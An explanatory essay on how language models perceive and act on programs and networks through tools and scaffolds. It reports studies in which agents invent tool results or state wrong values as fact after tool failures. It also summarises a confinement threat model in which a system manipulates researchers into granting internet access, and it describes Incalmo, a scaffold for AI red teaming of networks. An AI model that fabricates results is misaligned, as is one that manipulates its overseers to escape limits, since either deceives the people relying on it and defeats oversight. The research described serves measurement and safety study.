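Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, used harder material, mostly difficult problems from programming contests. They asked for the final output on a short run and a long run, and for the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, got these results on 400 cases, with missing answers counted as wrong:

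| What the model had to predict | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a short run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Output of a long run | 77.0% | 32.5% |
| Values partway through a loop | 65.5% | 7.5% |
| Values just after the loop | 63.5% | 11.8% |

The model got almost half of the short runs right with hardly any working, which few programmers could do at a glance. But most of its success depended on writing out the steps, as it did with long multiplication. That is more like Yudkowsky's human programmer, who reads line by line, than like an AI that sees the whole program at once. On thirty inputs to one routine from a software library, GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of 120 answers right, and the other six settings that Chen and colleagues tested produced no right answers. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so scores would probably be higher now.

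Training a model on records of running programs can make it much better at predicting what code will do. Meta trained its Code World Model on step-by-step records of Python programs as they ran. Chen and colleagues report that, in a version with 8 billion parameters, adding these records raised the score on CRUXEval, which tests such predictions, from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. The same version's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, hardly changed (18.6 percent without the records and 18.4 with them), so a model can evidently get much better at prediction without getting better at a job that involves code. According to *CWM* (2025), the full model scored 94 percent on CRUXEval when it reasoned in ordinary language first, and 88 percent when it predicted the run line by line, which took fewer than half as many tokens.

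What models have learned is also tied to how people normally write code. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes a test that leaves a program unchanged but alters the rules of its language, for instance by making the plus sign subtract. Models tended to rely on what the symbols usually mean. This works well on conventional code, but it could cause trouble on a network where the administrators have their own conventions.

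### One packet in three forms

Network traffic reaches a language model as text, and somebody has to decide what the text will contain. Each packet sent under version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) begins with a header, usually of 20 bytes. Here is one in hexadecimal, a notation that writes each byte as two characters:

`4500 003c 1c46 4000 4006 0354 0a00 020f 0a00 0514`

The published rules fix what each position means. The first 4 is the version, and the 5 after it gives the length of the header in four-byte units. The characters 003c give the length of the whole packet, 60 bytes. Further along, 40 (64 in decimal) is the time to live, which limits how many more routers can pass the packet on before one discards it, and 06 means that the contents use TCP, the protocol behind most web and email traffic. The last eight bytes are the addresses of the sender and the receiver.

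A packet viewer is a program that decodes headers for people to read. It might reduce this one to a single line, and a person or another program might reduce the line to a sentence:

| Form | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| The hexadecimal above | Every field of the header | Nothing, but the reader has to decode it |
| "10.0.2.15 → 10.0.5.20, TCP, 60 bytes" | Both addresses, the protocol and the length | The time to live, the packet's identification number and the checksum |
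| "A ward computer contacted the records server." | What probably happened, in terms of the hospital's work | The addresses, the size and any means of checking the claim |

The lost fields can matter. Many systems send packets with a time to live of 64, so the value here suggests that someone captured the packet before any router had passed it on. A program can detect a damaged header by adding up the rest of it and checking the result against the checksum (0354). Neither check is possible from the viewer's line. The sentence's descriptions of the two machines must have come from an inventory or somebody's memory. If the hospital has since given the address to a printer, the sentence is wrong.

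A language model doesn't receive even the first form the way a processor does. The header is 160 bits, but the model gets tokens that spell out those bits in characters, and it has to work out the fields from those tokens. For most purposes it will do better with the viewer's line, as a person would.

### Inferring the state of a network

A complete record of the packets would still leave much of the network hidden. Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, describe a "hidden context" that shapes traffic without appearing in it. It includes how congested the links are, what other traffic shares them, whether the operator deliberately slows some kinds of traffic, and how the programs at each end adjust their speed. These factors also affect one another. For example, a video service may lower its picture quality when a link fills up, which frees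 capacity and changes conditions for everyone else using the link.

An agent also doesn't get a complete record. Someone has chosen which machines record traffic and which events go into the logs. The text describes the network as it was when a tool collected the data, and a machine may have restarted since. The volume of traffic can also be far too large for a context window. A link that carries a billion bits per second can move about 80,000 full-sized packets every second. If a viewer shows each packet as a line of 30 tokens, one second of traffic would take 2.4 million tokens, so a context window of a million tokens would hold less than half a second of it. The scaffold has to cut or summarise long results, and the model has to reason about what is missing, though it may invent it instead.

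Even a very simple question can require inference. Suppose an administrator's agent sends a request to a server and gets no reply. The server may be off, or a firewall (a filter that blocks unwanted traffic) may have discarded the request. Say that 90 percent of the servers on this network are on, that 80 percent of those would answer, and that a server that is off never answers. The chance that this one is on, given the silence, is then

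(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.64

The numbers are invented, but they show that a server can be more likely on than off even when it doesn't reply. Sending the same request again would add little, because a firewall that discarded the first would probably discard the second. Checking from another machine, reading the server's own logs or asking whoever is responsible for it would help more. Much of an engineer's skill lies in choosing checks that distinguish between the explanations, and having access to more bytes doesn't provide that skill.

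### Models trained on packets

Some researchers have tried to give models something closer to a sense for traffic by training them on packets instead of prose. ET-BERT adapts BERT, an early language model from Google. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) explains that ET-BERT takes in a packet's contents as pairs of bytes, with a vocabulary of all 65,536 possible pairs. It is trained partly by filling in hidden bytes, much as BERT learned by filling in missing words. Another model, netFound, uses the first 12 bytes of a packet's contents, along with header fields and information such as the time between packets. YaTC arranges the packets of a connection as rows of an image.

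Developers usually test these models on encrypted traffic, for instance by asking which website a packet came from. ET-BERT reportedly scored above 97 percent at telling 120 websites apart. If that result held up, it would be good evidence that a model can learn to perceive traffic in a way no human does. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, a paper for the networking conference SIGCOMM, repeated the test under different conditions:

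| Conditions for ET-BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets from one connection appear in both training and test data | 97.4% |
| The same, with random sequence numbers and timestamps in the test data | 19.5% |
| Each connection appears only in training data or only in test data | 28.0% |
| The same, with the pre-trained part of the model frozen | 10.9% |

The first result depended on a shortcut. Packets in a TCP connection carry sequence numbers that start at a random value and rise, so packets from one connection have numbers close together. A model trained on some packets from a connection could recognise others by their numbers and give the same answer. The shortcut wouldn't work on a new connection, where the model has no earlier packets to match.

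Freezing the pre-trained part tests whether the model had learned anything general about traffic before researchers trained it on the websites. Random guessing among 120 sites would be right less than 1 percent of the time, so 10.9 percent is better than chance but still low. Zhao and colleagues also replaced ET-BERT's pre-trained weights with random numbers and then trained it on the original version of the task. It scored 97.1 percent, almost the same as with pre-training.

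They argue that this failure was predictable. Good encryption makes a packet's contents look random, so there is no pattern to help fill in a hidden byte. Someone who perceived every byte perfectly still could not read the message without the key. The headers and the size, timing and order of packets are most of what remains visible. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) likewise finds that most of the useful information in strongly encrypted website traffic is in the sequence of packets, although in weakly encrypted malware traffic it is in the bytes.

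Zhao and colleagues built their own model, Pcap-Encoder, and trained it to answer questions about headers, such as whether a checksum is correct. It reached 71.0 percent on the websites with its pre-trained part frozen. Much simpler methods did better using header fields that networking experts had chosen, but they depended heavily on the addresses. Without the addresses, the best score fell from 82 to 41 out of 100, with every website weighted equally. Of the packet labels that Dubber and Lazar emphasise, the server's address was the most useful in this test.

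Models may still be able to learn from traffic despite the critique. netFound identified the website 90.8 percent of the time when it was given whole connections and all of its parts were retrained, even though no connection appeared in both the training and test sets. It scored only 1.9 percent on single packets with its pre-trained part frozen, but its developers had built it for whole connections, and Zhao and colleagues had to fill its input with copies of one packet. Zhao and colleagues also trained on fewer examples of the common websites than ET-BERT's developers had, and ET-BERT did better on whole connections when they restored the original proportions.

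Beltiukov and colleagues found signs that netFound had also learned something about the hidden context. They generated traffic in a simulated network, then changed how its routers managed queues, how senders responded to congestion and what other traffic was present. A simple classifier that read netFound's internal state scored 0.97 out of 1 at telling the changed network from the original. With ET-BERT the score was 0.46, no better than guessing. When only the response to congestion changed, netFound's score was 0.60. Each condition had only about a hundred connections. All four models they examined were a weaker match for the measurements experts use on real internet traffic than on traffic from controlled environments.

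These models classify traffic but don't operate networks. A developer could connect one to a language model as an extra source of information, much as Sah connected circuits for arithmetic. The language model would still have to decide what to do about a network connection that looked unusual.

### How human engineers manage

Human engineers can't perceive packets directly either. To investigate a slow connection, an engineer looks at traffic charts, searches the logs and opens a packet viewer, all of which give selected and delayed information. Engineers still keep very large networks running, so the fact that language models depend on text doesn't mean they can't be good at operating networks.

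This reply is correct, and it also weakens the argument from "native to software". If people can become experts without perceiving networks directly, a model that lacks direct perception may also be competent. But then being digital gives the model no special advantage here. Like the engineer, it is reading reports about the network, and its performance depends on what it can infer from them.

A model and an engineer read differently. A model can get through thousands of log lines in the time an engineer needs for a page. The engineer can spot a sudden rise on a chart almost at once, while a model that receives the same data as a column of numbers has to find the rise in the text. The engineer may also remember that the building lost power last week, and can walk down the corridor and find an unplugged cable.

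Yudkowsky made a similar point about chess in his 2000 message. He argued that Kasparov had an ordinary visual cortex, not a chess cortex, and had formed extremely powerful concepts about what he saw.

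## How a language model acts on a network through tools

A chess player who has chosen a move can reach out and make it. A language model that has worked out what is wrong with a network can only write text, and other programs have to turn the text into an action. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write out the process for a single tool call:

(τ, c) = M_call(q, s, T)

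z = τ(c)

y = M_resp(q, s, c, z)

Here q is the user's question, s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and T is the set of tools. In the first line, the model M picks a tool τ and writes a call c. In the second, the tool runs without the model's involvement and returns a result z. In the third, the model writes a response y. In an agent, y can be another call, and the sequence repeats until the model writes a final answer or runs out of steps.

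### One turn of the loop

Each step can fail. First, the model may write a call in the wrong form. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) used a scaffold that gave models the names of the tools but not of their arguments. Some models guessed "duration" where a calendar tool expected "duration_minutes", and some copied the placeholder "param" from the example in their instructions. In 79 of 175 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote at least one call that the tool's checks rejected.

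The scaffold then has to find the call in the model's output. Gurram's scaffold first looked for a line marked as the final answer and ended the run if it found one. Models sometimes wrote a call and a final answer in the same output, so the run ended before the scaffold carried out the call. This accounts for 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model used no tool.

A correctly formed call can also have the wrong content. In another experiment, Gurram changed one argument of a model's first call after the model had written it, for example from London to Manchester. The model could notice the change only from the result. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52 to 75 percent. In more than half of the pairs that went from right to wrong, the model never repeated the call with the correct argument. The seven models in this comparison were already old when Gurram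 published the results.

Once the scaffold has a valid call, a program runs it on a machine under a user account. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, one user's exploration of the computer where ChatGPT ran code for him, lists processes that belong to an account called "sandbox". The operating system checks what the account may read or change, so even a model that understands a file perfectly can't read or change it if the account lacks permission.

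The program may also take too long, so scaffolds usually set a time limit. Interactive programs often reach it. Suppose a program displays "Are you sure?" and waits for a key, but the scaffold returns output only when a program ends. The program will wait until the time limit, and the model may get a timeout message that doesn't include the question. Developers can avoid this by giving the model a terminal that stays open and shows the output so far.

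Finally, the result comes back as tokens, and the scaffold may shorten it. In long sessions, scaffolds also have to make room for new results, and they have usually done this by having the model summarise its work. Each summary can leave out details about why a repair failed, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search earlier tool output instead.

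Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, caused failures on purpose. They gave four models 30 tasks in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with real files and permissions, databases, a small web server and a restricted shell. A shell is a program that runs typed commands. In each faulted run, they set up one fault on a particular call, and every task had another route to the answer. These are some of the results, averaged over the models:

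| Fault | Right answer | Admitted failure or gave no result | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Program ended with an error | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Incomplete but plausible data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |

The low score for permission errors may overstate the problem, because an agent that stops at a locked file and reports it is often doing what the file's owner would want. Incomplete data did more harm. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table and indicated success. The agent added them up and reported a total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the right figure was 48,750. Agents seldom repeated a call that had returned such data, presumably because nothing in the result suggested a problem. The same can happen on a network, where a list of 200 machines cut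 to the first 100 looks just like a complete list from a smaller network.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, gave wrong or unsupported answers in 26 percent of all faulted runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19 percent, and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5 percent. The four models tested did not include the leading models of late 2026, which might do better. However, even DeepSeek-V4 gave wrong or unsupported answers in 27 percent of the runs with incomplete data.

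### A website that nobody can reach

A harmless repair job shows how the steps fit together. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory. When someone types a website's name, their computer looks up a DNS record for it, which gives the numerical address of a machine, and sends its request to that address.

Suppose a town library moves its website to a new server at 203.0.113.20. Nobody updates the DNS record, which still gives the old server's address, 203.0.113.10, and the old server is now off. Visitors' browsers wait for a while and then give up. The librarian asks an agent to find out why, and it goes through these steps:

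1. It requests the home page and gets a timeout. A timeout has several possible causes, and one is that the request is going to the wrong place.
2. It looks up the library's name and gets 203.0.113.10. This is a perfectly valid address, and nothing in the record shows that it is out of date.
3. It reads the settings of the library's web server and finds that the server's own address is 203.0.113.20.
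4. It asks the machine at 203.0.113.20 for the home page and gets it. The website works, so the record must be wrong.
5. It changes the record to 203.0.113.20.
6. It checks that the change has worked.

The diagnosis depends on step 3, because an agent that only looks up the record has nothing to compare it with. If the agent can't read the server's settings, it needs another source, such as an inventory of the library's machines or the librarian, who may remember that the site moved last week.

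Step 6 is harder than it looks because other computers keep copies of DNS records for a period set by the record, which might be an hour. Just after the correction, the agent's computer may still have the old copy, in which case its next request goes to the old server and times out again. An agent that doesn't account for this might conclude that its diagnosis was wrong and change things that were working. It should instead query the name server that holds the original record, then wait for the old copies to expire.

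Many guides to running a website explain all of this, so a model trained on a large part of the web probably knows it. Whether the model can use that knowledge depends on what it has access to.

### The same weights with different access

Now keep the model's weights the same and change only what its scaffold connects it to. The table shows what the agent could do about the library's website in four arrangements:

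| Access | Can say | Can find out | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | The usual causes of an unreachable website and how to check for them | Only what the librarian tells it | Nothing directly |
| Read-only diagnostics | That the record gives the old address, and what it should give | The record, the web server's settings, and whether the new server answers | Nothing |
| A shell without a network route | General advice, plus anything it can work out from local files | The state of its own machine, and any saved copy of the records there | Files on its own machine |
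| A shell with a network route and administrator credentials | That the record was wrong and now gives the right address | Everything in the second row, and the server's logs | The record, and anything else the account may alter |

Read-only diagnostics are enough to find the fault, and the librarian could then correct the record herself in a few minutes. The shell without a network route is more powerful in many ways, since the agent can write and run its own programs there, but it is much less useful for this job. No website is reachable from that shell, so an agent that tries the library's site and gets an error may wrongly blame the site for an error caused by its own lack of a network route. Trying a site that is known to work would reveal the mistake.

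Administrator credentials let the agent finish the job, but they also let it delete the records that direct the library's email, perhaps by accident. Credentials belong to particular accounts on particular systems. The password for the web server may not work at the company that keeps the DNS record, in which case the agent could change the website but not make it reachable.

### Narrow and wide ability

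The model without tools seems able to repair the record in one sense but not in another, and philosophers distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket or ball. She can serve in the sense that she has learned how and has done it many times, but she has no way to serve now.

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin draws a closely related distinction between narrow and wide abilities. An agent's narrow abilities depend only on what it is like internally, so exact duplicates have the same ones. Its wide abilities also depend on its surroundings. By this distinction, an AI system has the narrow ability to do something if it has the skill, even if it lacks the means or the opportunity. It has the wide ability if it also has the means and the opportunity to use that skill now.

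Copying a file of weights makes an exact duplicate of a model, whereas no two tennis players are exact duplicates. The models in all four rows of the table are duplicates, so either they all have the narrow ability to repair a DNS record or they all lack it. Only the model with administrator credentials can have the wide ability.

The encyclopedia also discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski but can still teach others how. A model without tools can likewise pass on what it knows. But the instructor's body has changed, while the model lacks only a connection and a password, which someone could supply in minutes.

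People often say what AI can do without specifying the situation. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) distinguishes the claim that someone can hit a home run from the claim that they can hit one on the next pitch. One of its examples of an ability claim about AI, that GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam, mentions no particular occasion. "This model can administer networks" is usually a general claim of the same kind. A hospital that plans to connect the model to its network on Monday also needs to know whether the model can administer that network on that day.

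The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the word "affordances" for the actions that things make possible, such as eating an apple or walking a trail. An AI system's affordances are the actions that its actual surroundings make available. For example, an open connection to the DNS provider, under an account with the right permission, lets the system change the library's record.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, build a vocabulary for AI auditors on this idea. They distinguish three sets of capabilities:

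- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage is absolutely capable of chatting.
- Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. The stored chatbot has to be running before chatting is one of them.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever the system could do after using its present affordances to get more. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there.

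Absolute and contextual capabilities correspond only roughly to narrow and wide abilities, because Sharkey and colleagues count the system prompt as part of the system. If a developer adds a software manual to the prompt, the system's absolute capabilities change, even though the weights don't. On a stricter view of what is internal, the manual is part of the surroundings, like a book on an engineer's desk. Either view works if people who report a test also report what was in the prompt.

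Reachable capabilities matter most for arguments about confinement. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only access to the outside world is a terminal for talking to researchers. If it is capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it an internet connection. The library's model can ask the librarian to look up the record and read out the address, then tell her what to type, without manipulating her. So the table's entry "nothing directly" is true, but a model without tools can still get a record changed if someone follows its instructions.

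Defining a capability by what a system could do given any hypothetical affordances is too broad. Suppose one affordance is a button that repairs the library's DNS record. A program that presses buttons at random would then be capable of the repair, though all the skill would be in the process the button starts. We therefore have to ask how much of the skill comes from the tool.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), Schneier argues that skill and ability meant the same thing for most of history, but that computers have separated them. For example, "script kiddies" know little about computers but can damage them by running attack programs into which more skilled people have put the necessary knowledge. Schneier expects AI to widen the gap, since people can now get similar results from a model with very little direction.

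His "ability" is close to wide ability, except that the skill may be somebody else's. A script kiddie has the means without the skill. The reverse may be true of a model without tools, and an agent with good tools could fall anywhere in between. If the agent repairs the record by calling a ready-made program that compares every record with an inventory, its success may be stronger evidence about the program than about the model.

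A failed test is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The model may not know what to do, or it may know but have a bad tool. Sharkey and colleagues note that tests of behaviour can show that a system has an absolute capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. A tester can give the model better tools or more permissions and try again, but nobody can try every combination.

### Describing an action and performing it

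A language model receives a tool's output as text and also produces text. The text format alone doesn't prevent the model from writing the tool's output itself.

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user told it to act as a Linux terminal and reply only with what the terminal would show. ChatGPT produced believable file listings. It simulated creating a file and could show the contents later. When the user entered a program to compute the first ten prime numbers, ChatGPT gave the right ones. It also displayed web pages, although it had no connection to the internet.

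It was faster because no program had run. ChatGPT had written down ten well-known numbers, as it could have if asked for them directly. The file existed only as text earlier in the conversation. By the definition above, ChatGPT had the wide ability of a model with no tools, though the conversation made it look as if it had a computer.

OpenAI later gave ChatGPT a real computer for running code. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* describes exploring this machine, which listed 8 exabytes (8 billion gigabytes) of disk space. It suggests that the figure is wrong and probably comes from a virtual disk that grows on demand. This real output was less believable than what ChatGPT had earlier made up for an imaginary machine, so plausibility is evidently a poor guide to whether anything ran. The scaffold's own record of the calls it carried out is much better evidence.

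In 2022 the user had asked the model to pretend, but it is worse when a model invents a result that the user believes is real. Gurram compared the reports of 13 models with the scaffold's records and found that the models reported results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5 percent of runs, depending on the model. The rate was 0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 38.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The method missed about a third of the cases that two language-model judges found, so the true rates were probably higher.

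Much of this came from the scaffold that ended a run as soon as a final answer appeared. A model that wrote its tool call and final answer together could only have guessed the tool's result. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, called tools in 61 percent of runs with this scaffold and in 93.5 percent when it could use its own call format. Gurram therefore treats the rates as properties of a model in a particular scaffold.

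Newer models seem to invent tool results less often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of what Anthropic published in April 2026 about its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier models often wrote out invented tool calls and results, as if a shell or a database had run. Claude Mythos Preview instead stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. It scored 84.8 percent on the part of the test about missing capabilities, compared with 61.8 percent for the best earlier model, so it may still invent results in some cases.

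A model can also run a tool properly and then misreport the result. Sethi and colleagues tested this with 688 questions about made-up company records, such as the balance of an account or the processor load on a server. Each question required the model to call a tool, which never returned a usable value. A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value anyway without a warning, or if it declined for an invented reason, such as a rule against discussing account balances. Passing on a garbled value as the answer also counted as dishonest, so the figures include carelessness as well as invention.

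Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses to 14.1 percent of the questions. When the tool reported an error, the rate was zero. When the tool reported success but the value was missing or damaged, the rate was 3.5 percent if the output broke off before the value, 23.3 percent if the value was garbled, and 45.3 percent if the tool had replaced it with the word "REDACTED".

Kaynar and colleagues got their worst results from cut-off data, but this apparent contradiction can be explained by how visible the gaps were. In Sethi and colleagues' questions, the cut removed the one value the model needed, so the gap was easy to see, while the remaining rows in the sales table looked complete. Results also differed for openly reported failures, where an error message helps but doesn't guarantee an honest answer. Agents in the sandbox gave wrong or unsupported answers after 15 percent of timeouts,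 compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sandbox agents had longer tasks, so they may already have collected other data to build an answer from, and two of the four were older, weaker models.

Simple measures can reduce the problem considerably. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, requiring the model, before answering, to write whether the retrieval had worked. The dishonest rate fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. They also found that none of the standard instructions in nine widely used agent frameworks (ready-made scaffolds) explained what the model should do when a tool fails. Kaynar and colleagues used a second model to monitor the agent and a program to check whether the values in the agent's answer appeared in any tool's output. Wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent.

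How an invented result affects the library depends on the agent's permissions. If a model without tools makes up an address for the new server, the librarian gets a wrong suggestion. An agent with administrator credentials could put the made-up address into the record, and the website would stay unreachable.

### People need tools too

Like a language model, a network engineer needs tools and access, and can't repair a DNS record without a computer and a password. The engineer types at a keyboard and reads a screen, and the commands run under an account that somebody has set up. If we don't consider the engineer less competent for needing these things, we shouldn't consider a model less competent for needing a shell.

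Access to a shell also makes the need for tools less restrictive. The tool in a weather app does one thing, which its designer chose in advance. A shell can run almost any program on the machine, including programs the agent writes itself. Even the restricted shell that Kaynar and colleagues used offered 24 commands, including one that runs Python programs. An administrator can do most work on a server by typing commands.

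Both points are right, and together they explain why an agent can do so much with so few tools. But they don't support the idea that a model is native to networks. Programmers designed shells decades ago so that people could control computers by typing. A language model can use one because commands and their results are text, and the model has learned from a great deal of text, including commands people typed.

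A shell doesn't remove the other limits either. It still runs under an account, on a machine that can reach only some parts of the network. Some equipment can only be controlled through a graphical interface or a physical switch. A human engineer can phone the DNS provider, prove who they are and get a lost password reset, which may be harder for an agent.

A language model has a broad ability to operate a network only when combined with tools and permissions, just as an engineer needs a computer and an account. No one can say definitely whether an AI can take control of a particular network without knowing what access it has. Owners can therefore limit what an agent does without changing the model, for instance by giving it read-only diagnostics when it only has to find a fault.

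Sharkey and colleagues suggest that skill and access may tend to rise together at high levels of capability, because very capable systems attract thieves and are more likely to be able to copy themselves to other machines. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has all of the model's narrow ability and can choose what to connect it to. But the library's passwords aren't in the weights, so the copy would have to get access to the library's network some other way.

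## How much of the skill lies in the model and how much in the software around it

When the library's agent succeeds with a ready-made program, much of the success may be due to the program. A tester can find out how much the model contributed by running the same model in different scaffolds, then trying other models in one scaffold.

### Changing one part at a time

Here is an invented example. An older and a newer model each attempt the same 100 network repairs, once with a plain shell and once with tools built for the job. The table gives the share of repairs they complete:

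| | Plain shell | Purpose-built tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Older model** | 10% | 40% |
| **Newer model** | 50% | 90% |

A developer who replaces both the model and the shell gains 80 percentage points. If she changes the model first, the model brings 40 points and the tools bring the other 40. If she changes the tools first, they bring 30 points and the model brings 50. Both accounts fit the same four numbers, because the tools are worth 10 points more to the newer model than to the older one. Statisticians call this difference the interaction:

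interaction = (90 − 50) − (40 − 10) = 10

One reasonable way to divide the credit is to average over the two orders, which gives the model 45 points and the tools 35.

Averaging is less helpful when the model and the tools help only together. Suppose the success rate is 75 percent for the newer model with the tools and 5 percent for the other three combinations. The older model can't make sense of the tools, and the newer one does no better than the older one without them. Averaging credits the newer model and the tools with 35 points each, although neither would have raised the success rate alone. The 70-point gain depends on having both, so it can't be meaningfully divided between them.

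The interaction can also be negative. If the newer model completed 85 percent of the repairs with a shell and 90 percent with the tools, the tools would add 30 points to the older model's score and only 5 to the newer one's. We should expect this pattern if skill is moving from the tools into the weights. If the scaffold still determines results on long tasks instead, its effect should stay large as models improve.

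Readers need all four numbers to tell these readings apart, and published comparisons often include only two or three. Even all four can mislead, because a model that scores 95 percent with a shell can gain at most 5 points from better tools, however good they are. Developers also train some models to work in a particular scaffold, so the model and the scaffold are not always independent.

### From special interfaces back to the shell

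Software engineering has a fairly long record of such comparisons. *SWE-agent* (2024) treated language models as a new kind of computer user with different needs from a person's. A person can ignore most of a long file on the screen, but a model has to process everything a command prints, so a long file can fill its context window with lines it doesn't need. SWE-agent gave models their own interface, called an agent-computer interface, and they did better with it than with a plain shell. According to *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026), the interface significantly improved agents' ability to navigate a project's code, edit it and run tests.

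The SWE-agent team later built mini-swe-agent, asking on its project page whether an agent a hundred times simpler could work nearly as well. The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, with a little more code to connect it to a model and a computer. The model's only tool is bash, a standard shell. Using mini-swe-agent, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 74 percent of the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench now uses the same agent for a leaderboard that compares models. Its full leaderboard compares whole systems, including some that make several attempts and review them.

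A hundred lines of Python can't hold much knowledge of how to repair software, so most of what produced the 74 percent must have been in the model's weights. Some of it may have been memory, since the problems come from public projects and a newer model could have been trained on the repairs. To tell whether interfaces still matter, we would also need to know how Gemini 3 Pro does with a more elaborate scaffold.

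*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares two models, each run in different harnesses. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and all but the largest gap could have been due to chance. But the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so the choice of harness would matter a great deal to a developer who pays by the token. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing with both models. In one harness, agents tended to idle until time ran out.

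The research organisation METR found something similar on longer tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Sceptics had suggested that METR's general-purpose scaffolds held models back, because companies had put much more work into their own. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) therefore compared these combinations:

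| Model | METR's usual scaffold | Company's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results | Claude Code, which can also start helper agents |
| GPT-5 | Triframe, which generates and rates several possible actions before each step | Codex, a simple loop with a better file editor |

METR then repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each scaffold would come out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

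The companies' scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage, since people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR's connections to both scaffolds were also rough. METR checked whether Opus 4.5 had run out of tokens in Claude Code, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the result. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in that scaffold, though METR doubts that its time horizon would have more than doubled.

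METR also mentions preliminary measurements in which Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If this holds up, the choice of scaffold could affect which model looks stronger.

These comparisons all involve competent general scaffolds, which run the model's commands and show it the results. Refining such a scaffold further seems to add little to the model's success rate. But adding specialist knowledge, or leaving out something the model needs, has a much larger effect.

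### A translator for network operations

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) developed Incalmo, a scaffold with specialist knowledge built in. It is for red teaming, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers tested it on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, where an agent had to get through several machines to reach the important ones.

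They first tried existing systems on ten of the networks, and these made almost no progress. Most of these systems had a language model write shell commands. The best was a shell with instructions written with help from a security expert, and it performed best with Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 percent of this system's tasks were irrelevant to the goal, and it got the commands wrong for another 6 to 41 percent. Its context window also filled up with detail. In one run, 108 commands left 54,000 tokens there, including a single list of file paths more than 30,000 characters long.

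In Incalmo, the model chooses among five kinds of high-level instruction, such as surveying part of a network, and conventional programs carry them out using methods that security professionals already rely on. Anthropic, which took part in the research, wrote in June 2025 that Incalmo "works like a translator". Other programs keep an organised record of what the system has found, which the model can query.

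Singer and colleagues then ran Claude Sonnet 4 on all 40 networks with each system, five times per network. A critical asset here is an important machine or set of data:

| Networks on which the system | Best shell-based system | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained at least one critical asset in at least one trial | 3 | 37 |
| Obtained at least one in every trial | 0 | 28 |
| Obtained every critical asset over the five trials | 0 | 9 |

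Both systems used the same weights, so what the model is made of can't explain the difference between 3 networks and 37.

The threshold for the first row is low, since one asset in one of five attempts is enough. Incalmo obtained at least half of the assets on 21 networks. In some runs, the model stopped after getting one asset, although it could have queried Incalmo for other paths to explore.

Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo one at a time to see which mattered, and repeated the test with ten models on ten networks. Without the high-level instructions, the models had to choose from 19 simpler actions, and none succeeded on any network. When the models kept the instructions but could not query Incalmo's records, they sometimes succeeded, but on 1 to 5 fewer networks than before.

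The choice of model made less difference. With the complete system, the ten models succeeded on 6 to 9 of the ten networks. Small models with Incalmo together succeeded on 9, while large models with the shell-based system succeeded on 2. If we divide the gain as in the invented table, most of it comes from the scaffold.

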